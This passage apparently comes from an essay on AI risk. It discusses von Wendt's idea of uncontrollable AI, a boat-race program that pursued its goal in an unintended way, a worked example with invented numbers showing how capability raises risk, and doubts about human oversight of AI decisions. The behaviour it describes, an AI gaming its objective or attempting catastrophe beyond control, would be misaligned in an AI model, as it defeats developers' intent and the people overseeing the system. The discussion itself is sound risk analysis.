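A program trained only on a boat race cannot stop anyone from switching it off, so the example does not come close to meeting von Wendt's definition of uncontrollable AI. It does show that a system far short of AGI can pursue a goal in a way its developers did not intend, without any desire for power or survival. The example leaves open whether a much more capable system would do the same when the stakes were high and people were trying hard to stop it.

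A sceptic can accept all this and still make a more modest argument. Whatever today's systems tend to do, they may not be able to cause a catastrophe, and if they can't, the present danger is small.

That is a judgement about particular models at a particular time, whereas the original argument is about what a whole family of methods can ever achieve. The more modest claim is easier to support but goes out of date sooner.

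A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would attempt something catastrophic if the opportunity arose, and a 0.1% chance that the attempt would succeed. The risk is then 0.01%. If a later model has the same tendencies but a 10% chance of success, the risk rises to 1%. Low ability keeps the risk small whatever the model's tendencies are, so a good record so far is weak evidence of how safe it would be with more ability.

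Better safeguards could make up for this. Von Wendt doubts an obvious one, making the system ask people for feedback on its decisions. People tend to trust an AI blindly, especially when they do not understand how it reached a decision, and checking everything properly would slow the system to human speed. He also told Heil that beyond some level of ability nobody will be able to predict whether a general AI could become uncontrollable, and that nobody knows where that level lies. He reasons that people barely understand systems such as GPT-4. This supports caution but does not show that prediction will become impossible.

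At the least, somebody has to check whether each new model's limited ability still keeps the risk low. A sceptic can avoid these checks only by showing that current methods will stop improving before they reach dangerous levels of planning, persuasion and hacking, and doubts about AGI as a whole do not show that.
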